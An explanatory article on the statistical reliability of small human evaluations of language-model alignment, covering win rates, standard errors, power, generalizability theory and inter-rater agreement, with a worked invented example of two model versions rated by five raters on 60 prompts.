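# How reliable small human evaluations are as evidence that a model's alignment has improved

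## What a small human evaluation of a model measures

In a human evaluation of a language model, people read and judge the model's answers. Developers often use one to compare the version already in use with a newer one trained to be better aligned, meaning that its behaviour is closer to what its developers or users want. It might refuse fewer harmless requests, for instance, or respond more carefully to someone in distress. No instrument measures such qualities directly, so researchers treat human judgment as the standard and check automated scoring methods against it.

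In most of these studies, a few people judge the answers to a few dozen or a few hundred prompts (the texts that users send to a model), and the average of their judgments is used as the evidence for an improvement. Other people or other prompts would have produced a somewhat different average, and it is hard to know how different.

### From prompts to a number

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation that followed the usual steps. Seven experts had spent about a year writing and selecting training examples, in Arabic and English, that follow a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on these examples gave better answers than a baseline model.

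The evaluators first assembled 150 new questions, separate from the training material, because a model may do well on questions it has practised without having improved on others. Each version of the model then answered every question. Chance already affects the results at this stage, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) had a small model produce five responses for each combination of a situation and a strategy (ask for clarification, refuse or assist), and human raters saw one of the five.

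Raters judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them, so their expectations don't affect the scores. Shuffling the order keeps a preference for the first answer from favouring one version. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) took both precautions in *FestDPO* when they compared four image generators, and then checked whether position affected the ratings. Average ratings differed by at most 0.06 points between the four screen positions, while their method scored 0.43 points higher than its closest competitor on a 5-point scale for how well the image matched the prompt.

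Raters can give their judgments in several forms. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Of these papers, 26% used yes-or-no judgments, 22% used choices between two answers, 22% used Likert scales (ordered steps, such as 1 to 5) and 21% used other numeric scales.

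Averaged choices give a win rate. The assessors in the study by Sencar and colleagues preferred the newly trained model in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%, and preferred neither in the rest. Averaged ratings give a score difference, like the 0.43 points for the image generators, and averaged yes-or-no judgments give a rate, such as the share of answers that are unsafe. A win rate counts a slightly better answer the same as a far better one, whereas a score difference includes the size of the gap but treats a step from 2 to 3 as equal to a step from 6 to 7. A rate of unsafe answers is closest to what people worry about, but a relative change in it doesn't show the starting point. For example, 40% fewer unsafe answers can mean a fall from 50 in 100 to 30, or from 5 in 100 to 3.

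### Who relies on the result

Laboratories are among those who use small human evaluations to compare models. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the then-new GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies (a sample of 677), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance on the model (507). OpenAI also assesses new models before release with evaluations built with its network of clinicians. An error in such a study can affect a very large number of users.

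Papers that propose a training method sometimes use human ratings only to check an AI judge. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe, and had another AI model judge the answers. To check that judge, they collected crowd workers' opinions on 50 randomly chosen comparisons, which are the study's only direct human evidence. The judge agreed with the majority of the workers on 75.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of the harmlessness ones.

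An outside auditor checking a developer's claim often did not choose the prompts or hire the raters, and so depends on what the developer wrote down. Research papers sometimes omit basic details. Mei and colleagues found that 23% of the papers they examined did not report the number of raters, and 15% did not report how many samples the raters judged.

### How small the studies are

The papers that reported these figures used a median of 3 raters and 170 samples, and sample counts ranged from 10 to 23,040. Only 9% of all the papers reported statistical measures, and none calculated beforehand how many samples it would need.

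*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the smaller human evaluations. The study tested an automated method of safety training on four small language models, and one of four annotators scored each answer. The table compares this study with two others. The totals in its last two columns are partly calculated by multiplying the numbers in each study's design.

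| Study | Raters | Prompts | Outputs judged | Single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 15 | 80 | 320 images | 9,600 |
| Li and Shen | 2 | 176 situations | 528 answers | 5,280 |
| Saha and colleagues | 4 | 30 for each of four models | 360 answers | 720 |

The numbers in the last column can grow very fast. The 15 raters in the image study, who were collaborators, lab members and friends of the authors, took a median of 36 minutes each to produce a total of 9,600 scores, all of which cover the same 80 prompts.

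In Saha and colleagues' human evaluation, the new method scored 7.94% better on safety than a rival version trained on a much larger set of human-labelled data, with an average of 3.50 against 3.24. The paper gives averages for each of the four models, and the new method was ahead on two and behind on the other two. Without Gemma 2, the overall averages are 3.60 for the new method and 3.61 for the rival. The percentage depends on where the rating scale starts, which the paper gives as 1 in one place and 0 in another. Counted from 1, the same gap is an improvement of about 11%. The human ratings add rather little to the paper's automated tests, which used far more prompts and also favoured the new method on safety.

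### How far luck can move an average

As a simpler case, suppose one rater compares two model versions on 100 prompts, always picks a winner, and picks the new version 62 times.

Variance, the usual measure of scatter, is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores. If each win counts as 1 and each loss as 0, the standard deviation here is √(0.62 × 0.38), or about 0.49.

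The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the study with new material. For *n* independent judgments, it is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. With 100 judgments, it is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, here from 52.5% to 71.5%. If many researchers ran such studies and calculated their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

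Researchers test for statistical significance to judge whether luck alone could plausibly explain a result. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the two versions were equally good. For 62 wins in 100 it is about 0.02, and by convention researchers call anything below 0.05 significant. When Sencar and colleagues compared the newly trained model with the baseline, the p-value was below 0.001. They then trained a further version that also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Assessors preferred it in 28.0% of judgments and the simpler version in 20.9%. The p-value was 0.166, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six if the two versions were equally good. The extra training may still have helped a little, and 150 prompts may have been too few to show it.

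That possibility depends on the study's power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if one exists. In the study with one rater and 100 prompts, the new version needs at least 61 wins to come out significantly ahead. If raters truly prefer it 60% of the time, it will reach 61 wins in about 46% of such studies. If the true figure is 55%, it will do so in about 13%. Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the improvement, because a version with a true rate of 55% reaches significance only when its observed rate is 61% or more.

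### Reliability and validity

All of these terms concern reliability, which is whether a repeat of the study would give the same answer. Validity is whether the study measures the right thing. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is reliable because its readings are consistent, but it is not accurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is unreliable, and is also no use for measuring temperature accurately.

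How reliable an evaluation is depends on what counts as repeating it. The chapter describes a hypothetical team that ranks ten models. The next day, a colleague reruns the evaluation with a slightly different prompt template, another random seed and some different annotators, and the top two models swap places. A study might well give a stable answer if the same raters returned to the same prompts, but quite a different one with new raters or new prompts. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, addresses this by splitting the variance by source, such as raters and prompts.

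Validity, meaning whether an evaluation measures what it is taken to measure, needs a different kind of check. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw bad answers, and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Hard cases make differences between models easier to see, but 39% fewer undesired answers on them need not mean 39% fewer for users at large. Sencar and colleagues built their data to express a defined framework, not to represent the range of opinion among Muslims, so their win rates are reasonable evidence of how closely a model follows the framework but would be poor evidence of what Muslim users prefer. Li and Shen combined five ratings into one score, in which safety and adherence to policy each count for 30% and usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality make up the rest. They point out that the score is not a probability of unsafe behaviour, and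 a model could improve on it just by becoming more useful.

More raters and more prompts of the same kind will make a study more reliable but not more valid. If every rater tends to reward long answers and the new version writes longer ones, a larger study will produce a more precise result that supports the same wrong conclusion.

### The running example

The running example is an invented study of fairly ordinary size. A developer believes that the new version of its model is better aligned than the old one. Both versions answer the same 60 prompts, once each. Five raters see every pair of answers, unlabelled and in shuffled order, and score each answer on a 7-point scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (excellent). Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's gives one difference for each rater and prompt, or 5 × 60 = 300 differences in total. The new version scores 0.25 points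 higher on average.

An average gain of 0.25 points may not be enough to show that alignment has improved, because very different results can produce it. The new version might score one point higher in a quarter of the pairs and level in the rest. It might instead score three points higher in a quarter of the pairs, two points lower in another quarter, and level in the remaining half. The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.43 points in the first case and 1.79 in the second. If the judgments are independent, the second case needs 17 times as many pairs to reach the same standard error. A developer might also hesitate to release a model that had become two points worse on a quarter of the comparisons, whatever its average.

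The 300 judgments are also not independent. If the new version produced an unusually good answer to one prompt by luck, all five raters would see that answer, and the luck would enter the average five times. If one rater likes the new version's tone, that preference affects 60 of the 300 judgments. Dividing by √300 would probably underestimate the standard error. By how much depends on how much of the variation comes from prompts, from raters and from particular combinations of the two. Depending on that breakdown, a difference of 0.25 points could be solid evidence of an improvement or could easily be due to chance.

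## Splitting the variance in ratings with generalizability theory

Classical test theory, the older approach to reliability in educational testing, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. The error may come from a harsh examiner, an unlucky choice of question or a tired student, but the theory combines them all in one term. In 1963 Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed generalizability theory, which splits that term by source. They developed it further with H. Nanda in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is now a standard reference.

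Generalizability theory treats the raters and prompts in a study as a sample of those that would have been acceptable. Each source of variation, such as raters or prompts, is called a facet. Researchers have to decide which other raters and prompts would have been acceptable, because their results generalize only to those. In *Generalizability Theory* (1992), a teaching module that shares its title with a later book, Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts college instructors with a PhD in English as raters of essays, and another who is interested in high school teachers. The first investigator's estimates may be of little use to the second. Similarly, ratings from psychiatrists are weak evidence of what crowd workers would have thought of the same answers.

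A generalizability study (G-study) estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance of single scores. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict how precise an average would be with different numbers of raters or prompts, without collecting new data.

### A model for a single score

In the running example, all five raters score both versions' answers to all 60 prompts. This is a crossed design, with 600 single scores. In generalizability theory, each score is an overall mean plus seven effects:

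*X* = μ + *v* + *p* + *r* + *vp* + *vr* + *pr* + *e*

| Effect | Meaning in the running example |
|---|---|
| *v*, model version | One version's answers are better on average |
| *p*, prompt | Some prompts draw better answers than others from both versions |
| *r*, rater | Some raters are more severe than others towards both versions |
| *vp*, version and prompt | A version does unusually well or badly on a particular prompt |
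| *vr*, version and rater | A rater favours one version more than other raters do |
| *pr*, prompt and rater | A rater is unusually severe on a particular prompt, whichever version answers it |
| *e*, residual | A rater's particular reaction to one version's answer to one prompt, plus random noise |

Suppose the new version averages 5.00 and the old one 4.75, so the overall mean is 4.875 and the effect of the new version is +0.125. One rater gives a 6 to the new version's answer to a question about medication. The question is hard for both versions (−0.5) and the rater is generally lenient (+0.3). The new version does better than usual on this question (+0.6), the rater slightly prefers its style (+0.1), and the rater is stricter than the others about this question (−0.2). Adding all these effects to the overall mean gives 5.3, and the remaining 0.7 is the residual.

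Researchers don't need to know each effect. They need to know how much each kind of effect varies. If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores:

σ²(*X*) = σ²(*v*) + σ²(*p*) + σ²(*r*) + σ²(*vp*) + σ²(*vr*) + σ²(*pr*) + σ²(*e*)

Each term on the right is a variance component. If σ²(*r*) is large, for instance, raters differ a lot in severity. If σ²(*vr*) is large, they disagree about which version is better, which is a more serious problem for a developer comparing the two versions.

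### Coefficients for ranking and for absolute levels

Averaging over several prompts and raters reduces the error, but it reduces each component at a different rate. Variation between prompts shrinks with the number of prompts, *n*(*p*), variation between raters shrinks with the number of raters, *n*(*r*), and the residual shrinks with the number of ratings of each version, which is the product of the two. If the aim is to rank several models, only the effects that can change their order count as error:

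σ²(relative error) = σ²(*vp*)/*n*(*p*) + σ²(*vr*)/*n*(*r*) + σ²(*e*)/(*n*(*p*) × *n*(*r*))

A severe rater lowers every model's score equally and leaves the order alone. The severity does matter if the question is whether a model reaches some fixed level, such as an average of 5 out of 7. The error is then larger:

σ²(absolute error) = σ²(relative error) + σ²(*p*)/*n*(*p*) + σ²(*r*)/*n*(*r*) + σ²(*pr*)/(*n*(*p*) × *n*(*r*))

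The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between the models, when only relative error counts:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(*v*) / (σ²(*v*) + σ²(relative error))

The dependability coefficient has the same form with absolute error in place of relative error, so it can't be higher than the generalizability coefficient.

Brennan works through an example that measures students rather than models. The variance is 0.25 for real differences between students, 0.15 for the interaction of student and essay prompt, 0.04 for the interaction of student and rater, and 0.12 for the residual. With three prompts and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or .74. The absolute error variance also includes differences in prompt difficulty and rater severity,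 which add 0.03 and lower the coefficient, now called the dependability coefficient, to .68.

The same example shows why splitting the error is useful. In classical test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. If the students write six essays instead of three, the formula predicts a rise from .74 to .85, but the variance components give only .82. The formula's estimate is too high because it halves all of the error, while adding prompts doesn't reduce the part that comes from a rater happening to like a particular student's writing.

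Both coefficients also depend on which facets the researcher treats as samples. In Brennan's example, an investigator who would always use the same three essay prompts can treat the prompts as fixed. The coefficient then rises to .88 with no change in the data, because a student's knack for those three prompts now counts as part of what the test measures. But the claim no longer covers other prompts.

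It isn't always obvious whether to treat something as fixed or as a sample. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) discusses 419 school texts that two raters each scored on eight scales, including vocabulary, spelling and organization. The scales are fixed if they cover everything that matters about a text, but they are a sample if another research group could reasonably have chosen different ones, in which case the reliability is lower. The prompts in an alignment study are usually a sample, because they stand in for the far larger number of things that users will ask.

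### Why two model versions need a different measure

These coefficients are useful for leaderboards with many models but poorly suited to comparing two versions of one model, mainly because they depend on how much the models in the study differ.

Suppose a study of ten models has a relative error variance of 0.013. The difference between any two models' average ratings has twice that variance, 0.026, so its standard error is 0.16. If the models range from very poor to excellent, and their true averages have a standard deviation of one point, the generalizability coefficient is .99. If they are successive versions of one product, and their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the coefficient is .43. The standard error is 0.16 in both cases. A developer could therefore raise the coefficient by adding a few terrible models to the study, without learning anything more about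 the new version.

Two versions also provide very little data for estimating σ²(*v*). A 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from two values runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. The developer chose the two versions, usually because one is in use and the other is its intended replacement, so they are not a random sample of models.

The natural alternative is to report the average difference and its standard error, in points on the rating scale. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses variance components in much this way for automated pipelines, where the facets are items, instruction wordings and repeat runs. The paper's D-study predicts the variance of an overall mean, which directly gives a 95% confidence interval.

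### The standard error of the difference

Written out, a rater's scores for the two answers to one prompt are:

new = μ + *v*(new) + *p* + *r* + *vp*(new) + *vr*(new) + *pr* + *e*(new)

old = μ + *v*(old) + *p* + *r* + *vp*(old) + *vr*(old) + *pr* + *e*(old)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes μ, *p*, *r* and *pr*, which are the same in both. A hard prompt is hard for both versions, and a severe rater is severe to both. Four differences remain:

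- *v*(new) − *v*(old), the true average improvement
- *vp*(new) − *vp*(old), how far the improvement on this prompt departs from the average
- *vr*(new) − *vr*(old), how far this rater's preference for the new version departs from the average
- *e*(new) − *e*(old), the residual

The last three each have their own variance component, here σ²(prompt), σ²(rater) and σ²(residual). These are components of the differences, and each is twice the matching component of single scores if the effects for the two versions are independent and equally variable. The average of all the differences contains 60 prompt effects, five rater effects and 300 residuals, so its variance is:

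σ²(prompt)/*n*(prompts) + σ²(rater)/*n*(raters) + σ²(residual)/*n*(ratings)

where *n*(ratings) is the number of paired ratings, 300. If raters choose a winner instead of giving scores, the same formula applies with each choice coded as +1, 0 or −1.

Suppose the components are 0.60, 0.05 and 1.80. The prompt component of 0.60 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.77 points, about three times the average gain of 0.25. If the prompt effects follow a normal distribution, the new version's answer is worse on about 37% of prompts. Raters differ much less, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points in how much they favour the new version. The table shows what each component contributes.

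| Source | Component | Share of the variance of one difference | Divide by | Contribution to the variance of the average | Share of that variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.60 | 24% | 60 | 0.010 | 38% |
| Raters | 0.05 | 2% | 5 | 0.010 | 38% |
| Residual | 1.80 | 73% | 300 | 0.006 | 23% |
| Total | 2.45 | | | 0.026 | |

The standard error is √0.026, or 0.161, so the observed gain of 0.25 is 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.12. An analyst who treated the 300 differences as independent would get a variance of 2.45/300 and a standard error of 0.090. The gain would then be 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.006, and the improvement would look well established. The 300 differences carry about as much information as 94 independent ones.

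Raters contribute as much to the error as prompts do, even though they account for only 2% of the variance of a single difference, because the study has 60 prompts but only five raters.

The gain is 1.6 standard errors from zero if the claim is about other prompts and other raters. If the developer cares only about these five raters, perhaps because they are the company's permanent review panel, the rater term drops out. The variance then falls to 0.016, and the gain is 2.0 standard errors from zero. A claim about these 60 prompts and other raters happens to give the same result. If a report gives only a p-value, readers can't tell which of these claims it supports.

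Severity also cancels only when the same people rate both versions. Suppose that five people rated the old version last year, five different people rate the new one, and severity varies between raters with a variance of 0.40. Severity then adds 0.40/5 for each panel, or 0.16 in total, which is about six times the whole variance of the paired design. The standard error rises to at least 0.43. Even with pairing, some differences in how people use the scale remain. A rater who avoids the extremes will record smaller gains than the others, and this variation stays in the rater component.

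### Estimating the components

In practice the components are unknown, and analysts estimate them from the ratings. The classic method starts from a table of differences with a row for each prompt and a column for each rater, and calculates three mean squares. For raters, this is the variance of the five rater averages, multiplied by 60. For prompts, it is the variance of the 60 prompt averages, multiplied by five. The residual mean square comes from what is left in each cell after removing the row and column effects. The squares of those remainders add up to a total, which the analyst divides by 59 × 4 = 236. The components follow by subtraction:

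σ²(residual) = MS(residual)

σ²(rater) = (MS(rater) − MS(residual)) / *n*(prompts)

σ²(prompt) = (MS(prompt) − MS(residual)) / *n*(raters)

Suppose the five raters' average differences are −0.10, 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60. Their variance is 0.081. Even if all five favoured the new version equally, their averages would differ by chance, with a variance of 1.80/60 = 0.03. Subtracting this leaves about 0.05 for real differences between raters.

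Analysts now often use a linear mixed model instead, which estimates both the average effect and the variance components. In the R package lme4, the model for the running example is `difference ~ 1 + (1|prompt) + (1|rater)`. The intercept is the average gain, and lme4 reports its standard error. The two methods normally agree when the data are complete. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial based on simulated ratings, Kishore (2026) got the same components from both to three decimals. Mixed models can also handle missing ratings. Deleting 3% of the simulated ratings at random changed no component by more than .001.

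A mixed model gives the right standard error only if it includes the right terms. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a chatbot's answers about diabetes with those of clinicians, with three raters for each response. Its model had random intercepts for case and rater, which allow for difficult cases and severe raters. They don't allow for a rater who particularly likes the chatbot's answers, or for cases on which the chatbot does unusually well. The model treats that variation as independent noise in the residual. In the running example, leaving out the terms for it would be much the same mistake as dividing by √300.

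Both methods treat the steps of the rating scale as equal. Stanford AIMS Lab says this is usually defensible when the scale has five or more roughly evenly spaced categories. If many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale, Kishore recommends checking the results against a model for ordered categories.

#### One rating per cell

Each rater in the running example judges each pair of answers once. If a rater scores a pair three points higher than expected, they may have a stable view of that pair and would score it the same way next week, or they may have misread an answer. With only one rating per cell, both kinds of variation are combined in the residual. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem when a model attempts each test question once, and points out that only repeated trials can separate an interaction from noise.

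How the residual of 1.80 splits between stable disagreements and misreadings makes no difference to the standard error of the existing study, since the formula divides both parts by 300. The split matters to a developer who is considering asking the same raters to judge everything twice, because a second round would average out misreadings but leave stable disagreements as they are. If most of the residual is stable disagreement, the extra work would be largely wasted.

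Designs with fewer ratings per answer leave more sources of variance mixed together. When each answer has only one rater, as in Saha and colleagues' study, an analyst can't tell an answer that everyone would consider good from one that happened to suit its annotator.

#### Few raters, uncertain components

A variance estimated from five raters is very imprecise. If the estimates in the running example are exactly 0.60, 0.05 and 1.80, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.33 to 1.07 for the prompt component and 0 to 0.63 for the rater component. The standard error of the average gain would be 0.13 if the rater component were 0, and 0.38 if it were 0.63.

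The estimate can even be negative, when the raters' averages are closer together than expected by chance alone. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, notes that analysts often set such values to zero in later calculations. This convention is reasonable, but it can be misleading in a small study. If the true rater component is 0.05, about one in six studies like the running example will produce an estimate of zero or less. The analyst would then conclude that raters don't matter and report a standard error of around 0.13.

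One partial remedy is to widen the confidence interval, because the usual two standard errors are enough only when the standard error is well known. With five raters, Satterthwaite's approximation gives a multiplier of about 2.2 here, and the interval for the gain runs from −0.11 to 0.61. Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which carries the uncertainty about the components through to the final result. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this approach to put an interval on each of its coefficients, whose facets are language models and prompting strategies. A developer who regularly runs similar evaluations could also pool the rater component across them if the raters and the task stay much the same.

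### When a facet has only one level

Researchers often hold parts of a study constant without thinking of them as choices. In the running example, all five raters work from one set of instructions, and each version answers each prompt once. NCME calls this "the problem of one". When a facet has a single level, its effects merge with other effects, analysts can't estimate its variance, and the error estimates are biased.

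How much harm this does depends on where the hidden variation goes. Chance variation in a single answer is counted as part of the prompt component. This doesn't distort the standard error, because a new study would use new answers as well as new prompts. Variation from the instructions is a bigger problem. If a different wording would have made raters care more about caution and less about warmth, it might have moved all 300 differences in the same direction. You couldn't detect this from the 300 differences, and the 0.161 doesn't include it.

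Kishore's tutorial shows how large the gap can be. It simulates three language models scoring 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each model scores each text five times with each of four equivalent wordings of the scoring instructions, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the results show how the mechanism works and aren't estimates for any real judge.

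Repeat runs with the same judge model and wording agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, has a median of .93 across the 12 combinations of model and wording. But if other wordings and judge models would have been equally acceptable, a single rating has a generalizability coefficient of only .74 and a dependability coefficient of .67.

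The difference comes from how the calculation treats interactions of the text with the wording, the judge model or both. These interactions have a total variance of 0.278, compared with 1.089 for real differences between texts and 0.108 for noise between runs. A judge model that overrates a certain text does so in every run, so if only the runs vary, the 0.278 looks like real differences between texts, and the coefficient is 1.367/1.475, or .93. If wordings and judge models vary too, the 0.278 counts as error, and the coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or .74.

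The table gives some of the designs for which Kishore's D-study predicts the coefficients.

| Wordings | Judge models | Runs | Ratings per text | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |

Four ratings spread over two wordings and two judge models are more useful than five runs of one wording with one judge model. Repeating whatever is easiest to repeat tends to reduce the part of the error that was already small. With only three judge models, the estimate for differences in their severity is also imprecise, at 0.077 with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

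#### A bias that reliability doesn't reveal

Kishore also built a flaw into the simulation by making the language models' scores rise more with text length than the simulated human scores do. The average over four wordings and three judge models still does well on the usual checks. It has a generalizability coefficient of .93, correlates at .88 with the average of three human raters, and differs from it in level by only .01 standard deviations.

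None of the figures above reveals the judge models' bias toward longer texts. Because all the models reward length, their scores spread the texts further apart in a consistent way, and the analysis counts the extra spread as real variance between texts. This variance is 1.089 for the language models and 0.871 for the human raters. The bias therefore raises the generalizability coefficient slightly. Kishore finds it only by subtracting the human scores from the automated ones and relating the difference to length. The difference increases by 0.23 points for each additional standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words.

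In a comparison of two model versions, a shared bias of this kind becomes part of the *v* effect. An analyst can run a related check by adding the difference in length between the two answers to the mixed model as a predictor. The intercept then estimates the gain for answers of equal length. Interpreting the result takes some judgment, since a longer answer may be better because of what it adds. Kishore also had unbiased human scores to compare against, which an evaluation by human raters alone may lack.

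### Estimates from real ratings

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, ran a G-study with human raters. Thirty US college students of Chinese each wrote two stories from pictures and two email replies, all tasks from an Advanced Placement exam. Two trained exam raters and seven now-superseded language models scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. The students correspond to model versions, and the writing tasks to prompts.

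Researchers usually report reliability as the correlation between two raters' scores on the same task, which treats the task as fixed. Song and colleagues compared that correlation with the generalizability coefficient for one rater and one task, which treats both as samples.

| Raters and type of task | Same task, different rater | Different task and different rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human, stories | .750 | .566 |
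| Human, emails | .850 | .535 |
| Language models, stories | .540 | .392 |
| Language models, emails | .651 | .289 |

The human raters agreed more about the emails than about the stories, but a single email score measured a student's ability less reliably than a single story score. For emails, the student-by-task interaction had a variance of 0.297, against 0.054 for the student-by-rater interaction. The two raters largely agreed on how good each reply was, but the same student could write a good reply to one email and a poor one to another. An alignment study with high agreement between raters could have the same weakness if the new version's advantage varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

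The study's variance components also show how precisely two students can be compared. With two emails and two human raters, the generalizability coefficient is about .72, which many researchers would consider acceptable. The relative error variance is 0.297/2 + 0.054/2 + 0.088/4, or about 0.20, so the difference between two students has a standard error of about 0.63 points on a six-point scale. Two students would have to differ by more than 1.2 points before a 95% interval excluded zero. The coefficient is this high because the students differ a good deal in ability. Two successive versions of a model may be much more alike, and the same error variance would then give a lower coefficient.

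The generalizability coefficient for overall scores across both types of task, with two tasks of each type and two raters, was .81 for human raters and .71 for language models. The language models differed less than the human raters in average severity but disagreed more about how the students ranked, and only disagreement about ranking lowers the coefficient. One human and two language models were more reliable together than three language models. On the emails, one human and one language model were more reliable than one human and two language models. All raters were weighted equally, so adding the second language model reduced the human rater's share from a half to a third.

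All of these estimates come from 30 students, and the human rater components come from only two raters. The difference between the rater and task components is large enough to be credible, but the exact values for raters are very uncertain.

There seems to be no published G-study of human alignment ratings that separates the variance due to prompts, raters and their interactions with the model version. Among the closest studies, *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* estimates variance components for ratings of simulated conversations between clinicians and patients, and describes their reproducibility as suboptimal. It focuses on outcomes such as how authentic the conversations seemed and how good the feedback was, rather than on alignment. Messing's work and *Knowledge without Wisdom* treat language models and prompts as facets, in place of human raters.

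A developer planning an alignment study therefore has no published values to replace the invented 0.60, 0.05 and 1.80. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors likely to vary in actual use. Some existing data could also provide estimates. In Lee, Sim and colleagues' comparison of image generators, 15 raters all scored the same 80 prompts, which is enough to estimate every component of the differences between two generators, although the ratings are of images, not alignment.

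## How far raters agree when they compare answers

Few chatbot studies publish variance components, but many report how far their raters agreed, which gives some idea of how noisy a single judgment is. These agreement figures are easy to misread because papers use different coefficients and sometimes calculate them only after discarding the judgments that agreed least.

### Coefficients of agreement

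Suppose two raters each choose between the old and new versions' answers to 100 prompts.

| | Rater B prefers new | Rater B prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A prefers new | 50 | 10 |
| Rater A prefers old | 20 | 20 |

Percent agreement is the share of prompts on which they make the same choice, here 70%. Some of this would happen by chance. Rater A prefers the new version on 60% of prompts and rater B on 70%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the new version on 42% of prompts and the old one on 12%, so they would agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they go beyond that, as a share of the furthest they could go:

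kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales, and counts a disagreement between "better" and "slightly better" as smaller than one between "much better" and "much worse".

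Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The two raters picked the new version 130 times in 200 choices, and two choices drawn at random from the 200 would differ 45.7% of the time. The raters actually differed on 30% of prompts, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457, or 0.34. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters don't see every item. They advise against percent agreement. If raters pick each of two options about half the time, though, all three coefficients are close to twice the percent agreement (as a fraction) minus one.

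For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between the items. In the running example, the items are the 60 prompts and the scores are the differences between the two versions. The variance components were 0.60 for prompts, 0.05 for raters and 1.80 for the residual, so the ICC is 0.60/2.45, or 0.24. A second form of the coefficient ignores consistent differences between raters, which removes the rater variance from the total, and is 0.60/2.40, or 0.25.

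### Why an average can be reliable when single raters are not

Averaging keeps what raters have in common and shrinks their individual deviations. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability of the average = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Five raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.25 therefore have an average with a reliability of 1.25/2, or about 0.63.

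In a human check reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, nine coders read 50 responses to questions about state institutions and judged which country each response favoured. Krippendorff's alpha for the individual coders was 0.38, but the ICC of their average was 0.85. The Spearman-Brown formula gives almost exactly this value, since 9 × 0.38 / (1 + 8 × 0.38) = 0.85. For three coders, it gives about 0.65. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) also reports ICCs of 0.492 to 0.545 for single human raters and acceptable reliability for their averages.

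The formula assumes that the raters' deviations are independent. If all nine coders had taken the same view of a country from the same newspapers, that view would count as agreement, and averaging their ratings would not remove it.

A reliability of 0.85 here also means that the average ratings distinguish the 50 responses well, not that the overall mean is precise.

### Agreement in published studies

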